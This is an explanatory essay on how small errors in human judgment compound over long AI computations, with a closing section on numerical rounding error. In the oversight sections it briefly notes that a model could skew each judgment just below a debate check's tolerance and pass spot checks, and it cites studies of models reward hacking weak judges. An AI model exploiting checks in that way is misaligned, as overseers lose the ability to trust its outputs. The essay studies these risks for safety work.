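# How small errors in human judgment compound across long machine computations

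## Human judgment as a component of a machine computation

An AI system carrying out a long task often has to answer questions that no calculation can settle, such as whether a study has a serious flaw or whether a contract clause is fair. Its designers want it to answer them as a sensible person would, so a person's answer, or more often a prediction of that answer, becomes one part of a longer computation. People disagree and sometimes get things wrong, and predictions of their answers add further errors. How these errors build up over thousands of steps is a question for complexity theory, numerical analysis and machine learning. It matters most for supervising AI systems whose work is too long for anyone to read.

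*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students, and writes a plan in ordinary English for an AI model to follow. The model searches the literature for relevant studies, drops any with clear methodological flaws, and keeps only randomized controlled trials that measured final exam performance after at least six weeks. It then pools the results with a random effects model, a statistical method that lets the true effect differ from study to study, and looks for reasons their results differ. Much of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a flaw is clear takes judgment, and the answer depends on who is judging.

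In the paper's terms, the written plan is the *machine*. Formally it is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, but for a language model it is in effect a set of instructions in natural language. Where the plan calls for a judgment, the machine sends a question to a *judgment oracle*, which returns yes or no without revealing how the judge reached the answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses the same setup. The *transcript* is the full written record of the run, ending in the final answer. In the caffeine case, it would list every study the model found, with the passages that explain why each was included or excluded.

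The *length* T is the number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count every step, including mechanical ones. To see how human error builds up, it is simpler to assume that each step consults the judge once, so that T is the number of judgments. Later questions can depend on earlier answers. For example, if the model excludes a large trial during screening, that trial's data never reach the statistics, and the model may then try to explain a disagreement between studies that the trial would have resolved.

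Actual literature reviews show how large T can get. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes otto-SR, a workflow that uses language models to screen articles, extract their data and rate them for bias. Its developers used it to redo and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. The reviews drew on 146,276 citations, about 12,000 each, and every citation needs at least one decision to keep or drop it. A second abstract of the paper says the run took two days and the same work would take about twelve work-years by hand. Checking every step would use up all the time the machine saved. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about contracts, where misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. Every passage has to be right, but having experts read a whole contract to produce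 one training label would be far too expensive.

For the same reason, a person seldom answers the oracle's questions in practice. In the scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose, the models answer from their knowledge of what people tend to say, and human raters see only the few questions that the checking procedure sends them during training. After training, no human answers any questions. A model can therefore mispredict what a person would say, and the person's answer can itself be wrong. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) ask for separate evidence on each kind of error in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a draft of the argument a developer might one day make that a system is safe.

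### Why the judge is random

Research on how people rate studies makes it hard to defend modeling human judgment as the simplest oracle, one that gives a fixed answer to each question. *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2024) looked at 78 trials that had each appeared in more than one Cochrane review on high blood pressure. The review teams had all used the same rating tool, but their overall verdicts differed on 34 of the 78 trials (43.6%). Agreement ranged from 23.5% on whether the trial had generated its random sequence properly to 94.9% on whether the people assessing outcomes were blind to the treatment. The teams usually disagreed because they had picked out different information from the same article, though sometimes they had read much the same text and weighed it differently. A study of 1,604 trials that Yao and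 colleagues cite found better agreement, between 57% and 81% depending on the item.

Teams also contradict themselves, though less often. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* reports that 34 of 729 reviews gave different ratings for the same stated reason. One rated "No missing data" as low risk for one trial and unclear risk for another.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore model the oracle as random. Each question has a probability of getting a yes, and the answer is drawn afresh each time the machine queries the oracle. The *judgment distribution* is the set of these probabilities for every question the machine could ask. The randomness represents everything that varies between queries, including which rater gets the question and what that rater notices. Treating the draws as independent is an idealization, since raters with the same training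 tend to make mistakes on the same questions.

Under this approach, the correct answer to "does this study contain a clear flaw?" is a probability. In the caffeine example, the AI model drops a study and gives a probability of 3/4 that a person would call it flawed. If someone disputes this estimate, human raters answer the question, and the estimate stands if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4. The estimate can therefore be correct even when a quarter of the raters see no flaw.

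The *shift*, written ε, measures how far apart two judges are. It is the largest change in the probability of an answer on any single question:

ε = max over all questions z of | P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes) |

Here O and O′ are the two judges, for instance a panel of raters and a model's imitation of it. Suppose the panel gives 0.75, 0.10 and 0.50 on three questions, and the imitation gives 0.73, 0.11 and 0.47. If those are the only questions, ε is 0.03, because the definition uses the largest difference rather than the average. A single bad mismatch therefore makes ε large.

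The shift between actual panels can be very large. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, Cochrane authors and an outside panel rated the same 108 physical therapy trials. The Cochrane authors rated 66 of them high risk, and the outside panel rated 31 high risk. The average rate of "high" verdicts therefore differed by about 32 percentage points. The largest gap on a single question must be at least as large as the average gap, so ε between these two panels is probably at least 0.32. Anyone who offers a guarantee that assumes a small ε has to specify which people are the reference.

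### Three ways for a judge to be off

A judge can be slightly off on every question. Suppose the caffeine plan brings 1,000 studies to the flaw check, and the model's imitation of the raters is a little too strict, rejecting each study with probability 0.26 instead of the raters' 0.25. On average, it rejects ten extra studies. Asking the imitation again does not help, because more answers only give a more precise estimate of 0.26. But if the ten studies resemble the rest, losing them hardly changes a pooled average over the remaining 740 or so. It therefore helps to choose a plan in which small shifts in judgment have little effect on the answer. A number called the Lipschitz constant measures how sensitive the answer is to such shifts.

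Random error needs a different remedy, which is to ask several raters the same question and take the majority answer. A tired rater might skip the paragraph about students who left the trial and pass a study that most raters would reject, while the next rater reads the paragraph. If each rater gets such a question right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five gets it right about 94% of the time, but this takes five times as many judgments. Repetition can be needed even when ε is zero, because a perfect imitation of the raters makes their slips at the same rate. Buhl and colleagues expect errors of this sort to average out over the course of training, and worry instead about systematic ones.

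Suppose, finally, that nearly all the raters wrongly believe that a trial without a separate control group is worthless. Some trials give every student caffeine for one period and a placebo for another, in random order, so that each student serves as their own comparison. This is a respectable design, but the raters reject every such study, and a majority vote of five hundred raters rejects them as firmly as a majority vote of five. Measured against a competent judge, ε is now close to 1 even if these trials make up only 2% of the questions, so it is almost uninformative. A more useful number is the *wrong fraction* φ, the share of questions on which the judge is wrong, however badly, which here is 2%.

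If the raters share a misconception, the machine has to ask a different question, such as whether each student took both caffeine and placebo in random order, which a rater can answer without any view on control groups. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the general point that more samples help when the judge is noisy, but systematic error calls for different questions. The plan can also tolerate some bad answers. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, argue that because human judgment is already error-prone, an output that changes when a few answers change is not very meaningful. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or taking the majority view of several people. Only rephrasing has much chance against a misconception that all the raters share, and only if the new wording avoids whatever triggered it.

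### How small changes add up

The slight shift on every question is the main worry because it is the easiest to overlook. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that changes of order 1/T in the judge's probabilities "may add up to an O(1) difference in the final output probability" over T steps. Here O(1) means a difference that does not shrink as the computation gets longer. A longer computation would then need a more accurate judge to be equally reliable.

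Suppose the caffeine review follows a deliberately fragile plan that checks 1,000 studies and declares the whole literature unsound if the judge finds a clear flaw in even one. If no study has a flaw, a perfect judge never reports one, so the verdict is never "unsound". Now replace this judge with one that reports a flaw in each study with probability 0.001, independently, which is a shift of exactly 1/T. The chance that all 1,000 studies pass is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so the review reaches the wrong verdict about 63% of the time. A rater panel asked about any single study would almost never notice a problem.

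Measurement alone cannot practically achieve accuracy of order 1/T. For T = 12,000 judgments, 1/T is less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Estimating a probability near 3/4 with a standard error of 1/T would then take about 27 million ratings of one question.

Not every plan is this fragile. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent doing social science. Its claim holds if a majority of the published papers support it. If 66 of 99 papers are judged to support the claim, 17 of those judgments have to be wrong before the majority flips. If only 50 are, one wrong judgment is enough. The rule and the number of judgments are the same in both cases, so T alone does not determine how much a slightly wrong judge matters. Li and colleagues advise being suspicious of any argument that both relies on fuzzy human judgments at each step and is highly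 sensitive to single pieces of evidence.

The results in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* suggest that published conclusions may also be sensitive to judgment errors. After people checked the discrepancies, the pooled result became statistically significant in two of the twelve reviews and lost significance in one. This is weak evidence because the workflow also updated the reviews, and newer studies may account for some of the change.

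### Scalable oversight and debate

How far such errors spread matters most to people working on *scalable oversight*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes as the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system for behavior that people cannot efficiently judge. The usual strategy is to reduce a hard question to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue over a claim and narrow their disagreement until a weaker judge can settle it by looking at one small part. In the caffeine review, a second model would read the transcript and might object to the exclusion of one study, and human raters would then look at that study alone.

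In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on mathematics problems under a weaker AI judge. The model exploited the judge's mistakes less than it did without an opponent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy on unfamiliar scientific topics from 41.3% to 57.6%, which still left more than two in five answers wrong.

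Checking only one step saves a great deal of human effort, but it also lets small errors in. A finite number of raters can confirm a claimed probability of 3/4 only to within some tolerance, so a model that skews every judgment by slightly less than that tolerance will usually pass a check on whichever step its opponent picks. Whether the final answer is still right depends on how the plan combines the steps. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume in their safety argument that small variations in the input probabilities do not change the outcome of the whole computation. They were not sure how to support this assumption and left the box for its evidence blank. They note that if it fails, usefulness might suffer more than safety, because the debate procedure they have in mind gives no answer when a question is unstable.

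## How far the answer moves when judgments shift

How much a slightly wrong judge matters depends on the plan that uses the answers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues express that dependence as a single number. Take a machine M that ends its run with yes or no, and write P(M^O(x) = yes) for the probability that it ends with yes when its input is x and its judge is O. In the caffeine review, x is the research question together with the literature to search. The machine is *K-Lipschitz at O* if every other judge O′ satisfies

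max over x of | P(M^O(x) = yes) − P(M^O′(x) = yes) | ≤ K · max over z of | P(O(z) = yes) − P(O′(z) = yes) |

The maximum on the right is the shift ε. If the new judge's probabilities are within ε of the old judge's on every question, the probability of the final answer changes by at most K times ε. (The paper has < in place of ≤, but two identical judges would violate the strict version.) The term "Lipschitz" comes from calculus, where a function is Lipschitz if no line joining two points of its graph is steeper than some fixed slope, called the *Lipschitz constant* K.

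Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume a machine that gives the right answer with probability above 2/3. The right answer then stays more likely than the wrong one as long as Kε is below 1/6. If K is 1,000, each judgment has to be accurate to within about 0.00017, which no panel of raters could confirm. If K is 2, every judgment can be off by 0.08.

The definition compares O with every other judge, including very different ones, and uses the worst input, so K depends on both the plan and the reference judge. If a review plan is stable on most literatures but fragile on one that is evenly split, that literature determines its K.

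### Replacing the judge one query at a time

Brown-Cohen and colleagues remark without proof that K is never more than order T. The proof is short, and it uses a device that cryptographers call a hybrid argument. (The proof of their main theorem has a similar step, in which they alter the judge at one question per round.)

Suppose the plan consults the judge at most T times. Imagine a mixed run in which O answers the first k queries and O′ answers the rest. The run uses only O when k = T and only O′ when k = 0. Lowering k from T to 0 takes T swaps, each of which changes who answers a single query.

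Consider the swap at query k. O answers all the earlier queries both before and after the swap, so the same histories occur with the same probabilities and lead to the same question. Call O's probability of yes on that question p and the other judge's p′. From then on O′ answers everything in both runs. Let a be the probability of a final yes if the answer to query k is yes, and b the probability if it is no. The two runs end in yes with probabilities

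pa + (1 − p)b and p′a + (1 − p′)b,

which differ by (p − p′)(a − b). The first factor is at most ε in size, and the second is at most 1 because a and b are both probabilities. One swap therefore moves the final answer by at most ε, and T swaps move it by at most Tε. Hence K ≤ T.

The argument allows later questions to depend on earlier answers, because each swap compares runs with the same history, but it requires the judge to draw each answer afresh. It also gives a slightly tighter bound than K ≤ T. K is at most the average number of queries the plan makes when O is the judge, because the swap at query k cannot affect a run that ends before query k.

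The bound is often far too pessimistic because it assumes that every judgment decides the outcome and that all the small changes move the answer in the same direction.

### Four plans with a thousand judgments

**Every judgment must be yes.** The fragile review from the previous section declares a literature sound only if all 1,000 studies pass. The reference judge passes each study with certainty. A judge that passes each with probability 1 − ε gives the verdict "sound" with probability (1 − ε)^1000, which is about 1 − 1,000ε when ε is very small. K is therefore 1,000, the most that the general bound allows. At ε = 0.001 the bound permits a change of 1, and the actual change is 0.63. The actual change is smaller because some runs contain more than one false alarm, and a single one is enough to change the verdict.

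K for the same plan depends on the reference judge. If the reference judge passes each study with probability 0.9 and the review stops at the first flaw, the judge answers about ten questions on average, so K is at most 10. K reaches 10 because a judge that passes everything differs from the reference judge by 0.1 on each study and moves the verdict from almost never "sound" to always "sound". K drops from 1,000 to 10 only because the reference judge already gets the answer wrong nearly every time.

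**A majority at even odds.** Suppose the plan asks whether each of 1,001 papers supports a claim and takes the majority answer, and the judge is equally likely to say yes or no to each paper. Raising the probability of yes by 0.001 on every paper adds one expected yes to the count. The count already varies by about 16 from run to run by chance, so the extra yes seldom changes the majority. K is about √(2T/π), or 25, so the shift moves the answer by about 0.025. With a hundred times as many papers, K would be only ten times as large.

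**A majority with a margin.** Suppose every paper supports the claim and the judge recognizes this with probability 0.9. The judge says yes about 901 times, and a majority needs 501. Even a judge who is right only 80% of the time would reach the wrong majority with probability below one in 10^90. The answer changes only if a new judge's probabilities fall to about one half, a shift of 0.4. Slightly beyond that point, it flips almost completely. The steepest line from the reference judge therefore covers a change of 1 over a distance of about 0.4, so K is about 1/0.4, or 2.5. For 1,001 papers K is closer to 2.3, and it approaches 2.5 as T grows, so a longer computation does not need a better judge in this case.

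**One decisive judgment.** Suppose the judge answers 1,000 questions, but the plan reports only the last answer, on whether the evidence as a whole supports the claim. A shift of 0.001 moves the result by 0.001, so K is 1. But if the judge is badly wrong on that one question, the result is wrong however good the other 999 answers are. In the majority with a margin, about 400 more answers would have to go wrong to make the result wrong. This plan has the lowest K of the four, which protects it against a slight shift on every question, but it has the least protection against one gross error.

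### The sum of influences

A judgment is *pivotal* in a run if flipping it alone would flip the final answer. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2012), a set of lecture notes that treats such plans as voting rules, defines the *influence* of a vote as the probability that it is pivotal. When one judgment out of 1,000 decides the answer, it has influence 1 and the other 999 have influence 0. In a majority vote of 1,001 independent judgments, each equally likely to be yes or no, a judgment is pivotal only if the other 1,000 split 500 to 500, which happens about 2.5% of the time. When all 1,000 judgments must be yes and the judge is certain that each is, every judgment is pivotal.

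Call a plan *monotone* if changing a judgment from no to yes never turns a final yes into a no. For monotone plans with independent judgments, each yes with probability p, the *Russo-Margulis formula* states that

d/dp P(final answer = yes) = Inf₁ + Inf₂ + … + Inf_T

where Infᵢ is the influence of judgment i. The slope of the final probability is the sum of the influences. Russo published the formula in 1978, though according to *Influence in product spaces* (2012) Barlow and Proschan, and also Margulis, had versions of it earlier.

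The proof in *The Query Complexity of Certification* (2022) suits a shifting judge because it gives each judgment its own probability pᵢ of being yes. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the final answer is yes with probability pᵢA + (1 − pᵢ)B, where A is the chance of a final yes when judgment i is yes and B is the chance when it is no. This probability changes linearly with pᵢ, with slope A − B. In a monotone plan, A − B is exactly the probability that judgment i is pivotal. If all the probabilities move together, the slopes add up. The one-query-at-a-time proof wrote A − B as a − b and replaced it with 1.

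| Plan, with about 1,000 judgments | Reference judge | Sum of influences at that judge | K | Effect of a 0.001 shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All must be yes | Certain of yes | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| Majority | Even odds | 25 | 25 | 0.025 |
| Majority | Yes with probability 0.9 | Below 10^−200 | 2.3 | None to speak of |
| Last judgment decides | Any | 1 | 1 | 0.001 |

In the third row, the sum of influences and K measure different things. The sum of influences is the slope at the reference judge, where the probabilities are 0.9 and the curve is flat. K also covers distant judges, and moving to them takes the probabilities through one half, where the curve is very steep. For shifts well below 0.4, K therefore greatly overstates how far the answer can move.

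The formula changes when a plan is not monotone. *$\theta(p_c,{\mathbb Z}^d)=0?$* (2026), a work on percolation, separates positive pivotal judgments, where a yes produces the event, from negative ones, where a yes prevents it. The slope is then the difference between the two totals, so the sum of influences is only an upper limit on it. Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 studies in order, and the current verdict is reversed each time the judge says a study overturns it. The final verdict depends only on whether the number of yeses is odd or even, so every judgment is pivotal in every run and the influences sum to 1,000. If the judge is at even odds on every study, the positive and negative parts cancel and K is only 1, though the verdict is then a coin toss. If the correct answer is always no and the reference judge always gives it, K is 1,000, and a shift of 0.001 produces the wrong verdict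 43% of the time.

The caffeine review is not monotone either. Excluding a study that favors caffeine lowers the pooled effect, and excluding an unfavorable one raises it. But if excluding a given study always moves the result in the same direction, the plan is *unate* (O'Donnell, 2021), and most of the theory for monotone plans still applies. A judge does the most harm by finding more flaws in favorable studies and fewer in unfavorable ones. Being too strict with all the studies does less harm because the two effects partly cancel. K is based on the most harmful pattern, which seems prudent because people tend to look harder for flaws in results they dislike.

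Many judgments have more than two possible answers, such as a rating of low, unclear or high risk of bias. *Sharp Thresholds for Monotone Non Boolean Functions and Social Choice Theory* (2010) generalizes the formula to such cases.

### How large the sum can get

For monotone plans the sum of influences is usually far below T. Cerf (2024), in *The pivotal set of a Boolean function*, gives an elementary proof that it is at most

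√( T · P(final answer = yes) / (p(1 − p)) )

Each yes gets a score of 1/p and each no a score of −1/(1 − p), so that the average score is zero. The sum of influences equals the average product of the total score and the final answer, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. The sum can therefore be large only if the final answer tracks the total score closely. But the total of T independent scores typically differs from zero only by order √T, which limits how large the sum of influences can be.

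At even odds, the majority has the largest sum of any monotone plan, about 0.8√T. O'Donnell's textbook gives the simple bound √T and extends it to unate plans. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' debate procedure for noisy judges saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. A majority meets that condition easily when the margin is clear, but just misses it when the split is even.

Cerf's bound grows as p approaches 0 or 1. For fixed p, the sum of influences is at most a constant times √T, but *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) includes an exercise showing that it can be of order T if p depends on T. One example is the plan in which all judgments must be yes. With 1,000 judgments and p = 0.999, its sum of influences is 368, compared with 25 for a majority vote in which yes and no are equally likely. Judgments close to certainty make for the most fragile plans because,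 when a judge is nearly always right, there is little random variation to mask one extra error.

The sum of influences also has a lower limit. A theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial, which O'Donnell's textbook proves, implies that this sum is at least of order log T if a plan treats all judgments alike and is about equally likely to answer yes or no when each judgment is at even odds. A rule called Tribes comes close to this minimum. Suppose the judge answers 623 questions in 89 groups of seven, and the final answer is yes if any group is unanimously yes. At even odds the final answer is yes about half the time, and the sum of influences is about 5, compared with about 20 for a majority vote on the same questions. But seven wrong answers in one group are enough to force a yes, so lowering K in this way makes the plan easier to overturn with a few targeted errors.

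### When answers determine the next question

In most real plans, each answer affects what the machine asks next. The standard model is a *decision tree*, a branching chart with a question at each fork and a final answer at the end of each path. A tree 20 questions deep can contain more than a million different questions, but any one run reaches at most 20 of them. A question that the run never reaches cannot be pivotal. *Top-down induction of decision trees* (2019) observes that the influences therefore sum to at most the average number of questions asked, however many the tree contains.

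The bound is even tighter for monotone trees. O'Donnell and Servedio proved in *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time* that when yes and no are equally likely, the influences sum to at most the square root of the average number of questions asked. The argument resembles Cerf's. The final answer can correlate with the surplus of yeses over noes only among the questions on the path taken, and after d fair answers that surplus is typically about √d. O'Donnell and Servedio show that choosing later questions based on earlier answers does not increase the typical surplus.

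*Every decision tree has an influential variable* (O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues, 2005) gives a version of the bound for other probabilities. The chances of being pivotal sum to at most √(Δ / 4p(1 − p)), where Δ is the average number of questions asked. This bound is close to the true value for the fragile review. If each of the 1,000 studies passes with probability p = 0.999 and the review stops at the first flaw, Δ is about 632, the bound is 398, and the actual sum is 368.

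Adaptive plans often lose this square-root advantage because they are not monotone. Suppose the first judgment, whether a study measured memory or attention, decides which checklist the machine applies. Either answer may help or hurt the final result, depending on what follows. For such plans, the only general limit on the sum of influences is the average number of questions. The review that keeps reversing its verdict reaches that limit.

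Adaptivity also tends to concentrate influence. O'Donnell, Saks and their coauthors proved that if a tree of depth d is equally likely to end in yes or no, some question in it has influence at least 1/d. So if such a plan asks at most 20 questions per run, at least one judgment has influence of 5% or more, even if the tree contains a million questions. In a majority vote of 1,001 judgments, each has influence of about 2.5%. Extra human ratings are probably most useful on the early questions that decide which branch the plan takes, because every run reaches them.

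### What a Lipschitz bound leaves open

A small K limits how far the final answers from two judges can differ, but both answers may be wrong. A plan that ignores the judge and always reports that caffeine works has K equal to 0. If a panel shares a misconception and a model imitates the panel perfectly, ε is 0 and both lead to the same wrong answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the judge in any practical system is likely to be flawed, and leave open whether their results extend to a judge that is wrong on some subset of questions.

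The bound also depends on the worst question, even if the plan never uses it. Suppose a new judge agrees with the old one on 981 of 1,001 evenly balanced papers but says no to the other 20 every time. The largest shift, ε, is 0.5, so K times ε is about 12.6, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't change by more than 1. Multiplying each judgment's influence by its own shift and adding the results gives 0.25, and the true change is 0.24. This weighted sum is more informative when a few judgments are badly off, but it requires knowing which ones.

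Independence is a further assumption, and an example in *Influence and sharp-threshold theorems for monotonic measures* shows that without it, the pass rates alone do not determine how far the answer moves. In terms of the caffeine review, a coin toss assigns the whole review to either a lenient panel, which passes each study with probability 2/3, or a strict panel, which passes each with probability 1/3. Across many reviews each study passes half the time, but the majority verdict depends almost entirely on the panel, and flipping one judgment almost never changes it. Yet the probability of a favorable majority is about 2/3 if a given study passed and only about 1/3 if it failed, because one study's result is evidence of which panel is judging. If the lenient panel handles slightly more of the reviews, so that each study's pass rate rises by 0.001, the probability of a favorable majority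 rises by 0.003. With independent judgments it would rise by 0.025.

In practice, the hardest part is finding K for a plan written in ordinary language. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate their theorem with the caffeine review but give no value of K for it. K depends on how the model divides the work. For example, an instruction to drop flawed studies might become one question per study, or five questions, any of which can exclude the study. When the judge is nearly certain, the second version is about five times as sensitive to the same shift in judgment.

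Testing directly whether K is about 1 by shifting every judgment by 0.01 means detecting a change of about 0.01 in the final probability. If the answer is close to even odds, getting the standard error of that change down to 0.0025 takes about 80,000 complete runs with each judge. One can instead take finished transcripts, flip one randomly chosen judgment in each, and rerun what follows, which takes less computation. The share of final answers that change, multiplied by the number of judgments, estimates the sum of influences.

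That estimate describes only the slope at the reference judge, on the inputs the experimenter tried. For the majority with a margin, it would be zero, even though the answer collapses after a shift of 0.4. The same plan would give about 25 on a literature where the evidence is nearly balanced. A developer who wants to rely on a small K therefore also needs evidence that the cases the system will handle have a margin.

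## How rounding errors accumulate in numerical computation

The oldest theory of small errors in long computations is about rounding. A computer keeps only a fixed number of significant digits, so almost every addition or multiplication introduces a tiny error, and a large calculation contains billions of them. In the mid-twentieth century, numerical analysts worked out when these errors matter. Much of what they found also applies to computations that rely on slightly wrong human judgments.

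### Forward error, backward error and conditioning

Suppose a program should compute y = f(x) but returns ŷ. The *forward error* is the distance between ŷ and y. *What Is Backward Error?* (Nicholas Higham, 2020) defines the *backward error* as the smallest change to the input x that would make ŷ exactly right. Both are usually relative, so an error of 1 in 1,000 is written as 0.001.

James Wilkinson, who developed backward error analysis in the 1950s and 1960s, had encountered the difference between forward and backward error during the Second World War, when he solved twelve linear equations on a desk calculating machine. Hammarling and Higham recount that he worked to ten digits and saw signs that at most six digits of his solution could be right. Yet when he put the solution back into the equations, they balanced far better than he expected. He had exactly solved a set of equations almost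 identical to his own, so the backward error was tiny even if the solution itself had a larger error, called the forward error.

The *condition number* connects the two. It is the largest factor by which f can magnify a very small relative change in its input:

cond(f, x) = lim (η → 0) of the largest value of |f(x + Δx) − f(x)| / (η|f(x)|) over all |Δx| ≤ η|x|

As a rule of thumb, the forward error is at most roughly the condition number times the backward error. Suppose students in a caffeine trial average 71.0 on the exam and the placebo group averages 70.5. An error of 0.1% in the first average is 0.071 points, which is 14% of the difference of 0.5. The condition number is 142, and more careful subtraction can't reduce it because conditioning is a property of the problem. *Stability* is a property of the algorithm, as Higham (2020) explains in *What is Numerical Stability?*. An algorithm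 is *backward stable* if its backward error is always small.

A run with a slightly wrong judge is an exact run with slightly different judgments. The shift ε therefore acts as a backward error and K as a condition number, although K measures absolute changes and covers distant judges as well as nearby ones. By Higham's standard, an answer is as good as anyone can expect if the backward error is no larger than the uncertainty in the data. Suppose two equally competent panels differ by up to 0.05 on the questions in a plan. An imitation within 0.05 of one panel then gives an answer about as defensible as the other panel's. If K is so large that the two panels reach different conclusions, a better imitation won't resolve the disagreement, and the plan needs to change.

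### When errors fade, add up or multiply

Many computations repeat a step, each time starting from the previous result. Let s(t) be the correct result after t steps and ŝ(t) the computed one, and let F be the step, so that s(t+1) = F(s(t)). The computed version adds a fresh error of at most δ each time. Suppose also that F has Lipschitz constant L, so that two results a distance d apart are at most L·d apart one step later. If e(t) is the distance between ŝ(t) and s(t), then

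e(t+1) ≤ L·e(t) + δ

The first term is the old error after one more step, and the second is the new error. If the computation starts with no error, applying the inequality T times gives

e(T) ≤ δ(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1))

When L is below 1, the sum never exceeds 1/(1 − L), so the error stays below δ/(1 − L) however long the computation runs. When L is 1, the bound is Tδ. When L is above 1, it is δ(L^T − 1)/(L − 1), which grows exponentially. With δ = 0.001, the bounds are:

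| L | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.17 | About 2,100 |

At 100 steps the last two rows look much alike, so a short pilot run may not reveal which regime a computation is in.

A literature review could fall into any of the three cases. If the model keeps a running estimate and moves it a tenth of the way toward each new study, L is 0.9 and old misreadings fade. If it keeps a running count of supportive studies, L is 1 and every miscount stays in the total. L can exceed 1 if the current estimate affects how the model reads the next study, because a slightly high estimate makes the model more lenient toward favorable studies, which raises the estimate further.

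The bound K ≤ T from the previous section is the case L = 1, where each query adds a new error of ε. The probabilities of a final yes or no therefore never diverge exponentially, even when quantities inside the computation do. Errors do grow exponentially in some systems that learn to act by imitation.

### Solving an equation step by step

The recursion is the standard tool for analyzing programs that predict how something changes over time. Suppose the rate of change of y is f(y). Euler's method takes steps of length h, replacing y with y + h·f(y) each time. If f has Lipschitz constant C, one step has L = 1 + hC. Treating the rate as constant during a step creates a fresh error of at most h²M/2, where M limits how fast the rate itself changes. Reaching time τ takes τ/h steps, and (1 + hC)^(τ/h) is at most e^(Cτ), so

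error at time τ ≤ (hM/2C)(e^(Cτ) − 1)

The bound grows exponentially with the length of time covered, but not with the number of steps. Halving the step size h doubles the number of steps but halves the total error, because the new error at each step is four times smaller.

Shortening the steps reduces the error bound only until rounding matters. If each step also adds a rounding error of up to r, the factor hM/2 becomes hM/2 + r/h, which is smallest at a step size of h = √(2r/M) and grows if the steps are any shorter. Something similar probably applies to splitting a hard judgment into easier ones. More pieces help while they make each answer much more accurate, but if every answer has some minimum error, the extra answers eventually add more error than they remove.

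Whether errors grow also depends on the method. IEEE's *Numerical stability* describes a stable time-stepping method as one that does not amplify errors from one step to the next. Suppose y decreases at a rate of 100 times its value per second, so the true solution falls almost to zero within a tenth of a second. Each Euler step of length h multiplies y, and any error in it, by 1 − 100h. With h = 0.03 that factor is −2, so errors double in size at every step. The *backward* Euler method uses the rate at the end of the step instead of the beginning. For the same problem, it divides errors by 1 + 100h, which is 4 here, so errors shrink for any step length.

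### Linear and square-root growth

The bounds so far are usually far too pessimistic for rounding errors, because they assume that every error is as large as possible and points in the same direction. The traditional bound for n operations is nu/(1 − nu), where u, the *unit roundoff*, is the largest relative error from rounding one result. In the 16-bit format FP16, u is about 0.0005, so the bound becomes meaningless at around 2,000 operations. But when Higham and Mary multiplied and summed random numbers in this format (*A New Approach to Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, 2019), the error was only about 1% at lengths where the bound could not guarantee a single correct digit.

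Rounding errors usually add up to less than the worst case because errors of opposite sign cancel. If n errors are independent and average zero, their variances add, so the typical total is of order √n·u instead of n·u, where u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. For a million operations, the difference is a factor of 1,000. In 1961 Wilkinson expected statistical effects to replace the function of n in an error bound with something "no bigger than its square root" (quoted in Hallman, *Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis*, 2020). Higham and Mary turned this rule of thumb into a theorem by proving that the product of n rounding factors, each between 1 − u and 1 + u, is likely to differ from 1 by at most about λ√n·u. The probability depends on λ and hardly at all on n, and for λ = 4 it is 99.93%.

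The theorem assumes that the errors average zero and are independent. Real rounding errors are neither random nor fully independent, but the bound still works well. Higham and Mary factored 1,139 matrices from real applications, and with λ = 1 the bound failed for only two.

They also constructed two cases where it does fail. One is a sum of 100 million nonnegative terms in 32-bit arithmetic. After about a million terms, the total is so large that adding another term often leaves it unchanged. Every such error makes the total too small, so the errors no longer average zero. In the other case, the program repeatedly adds the same number and makes the same rounding error each time until the total passes a power of two. If a judge misreads the same kind of question in the same way a thousand times, the errors add up in much the same way.

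Computers can avoid some accumulation of rounding error by rounding at random. In *stochastic rounding*, a number three tenths of the way from one representable value to the next rounds up with probability 0.3 and down with probability 0.7. Connolly, Higham and Mary prove in *Stochastic Rounding and Its Probabilistic Backward Error Analysis* that the resulting errors average zero whatever the earlier errors were. This method works because the computer can calculate where the number lies between its neighbors, but nobody can correct a human judgment this way without already knowing the right answer.

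### The Vancouver stock index

The Vancouver Stock Exchange started an index at 1,000 in January 1982. Its software calculated each new value to four decimal places, cut off the last digit, and used the shortened value in the next update. The index often changed as many as 3,000 times a day, according to a *Toronto Star* report quoted in an unpublished note by the computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985). By late November 1983 the index stood at 524.811, but the correct value was 1,098.892.

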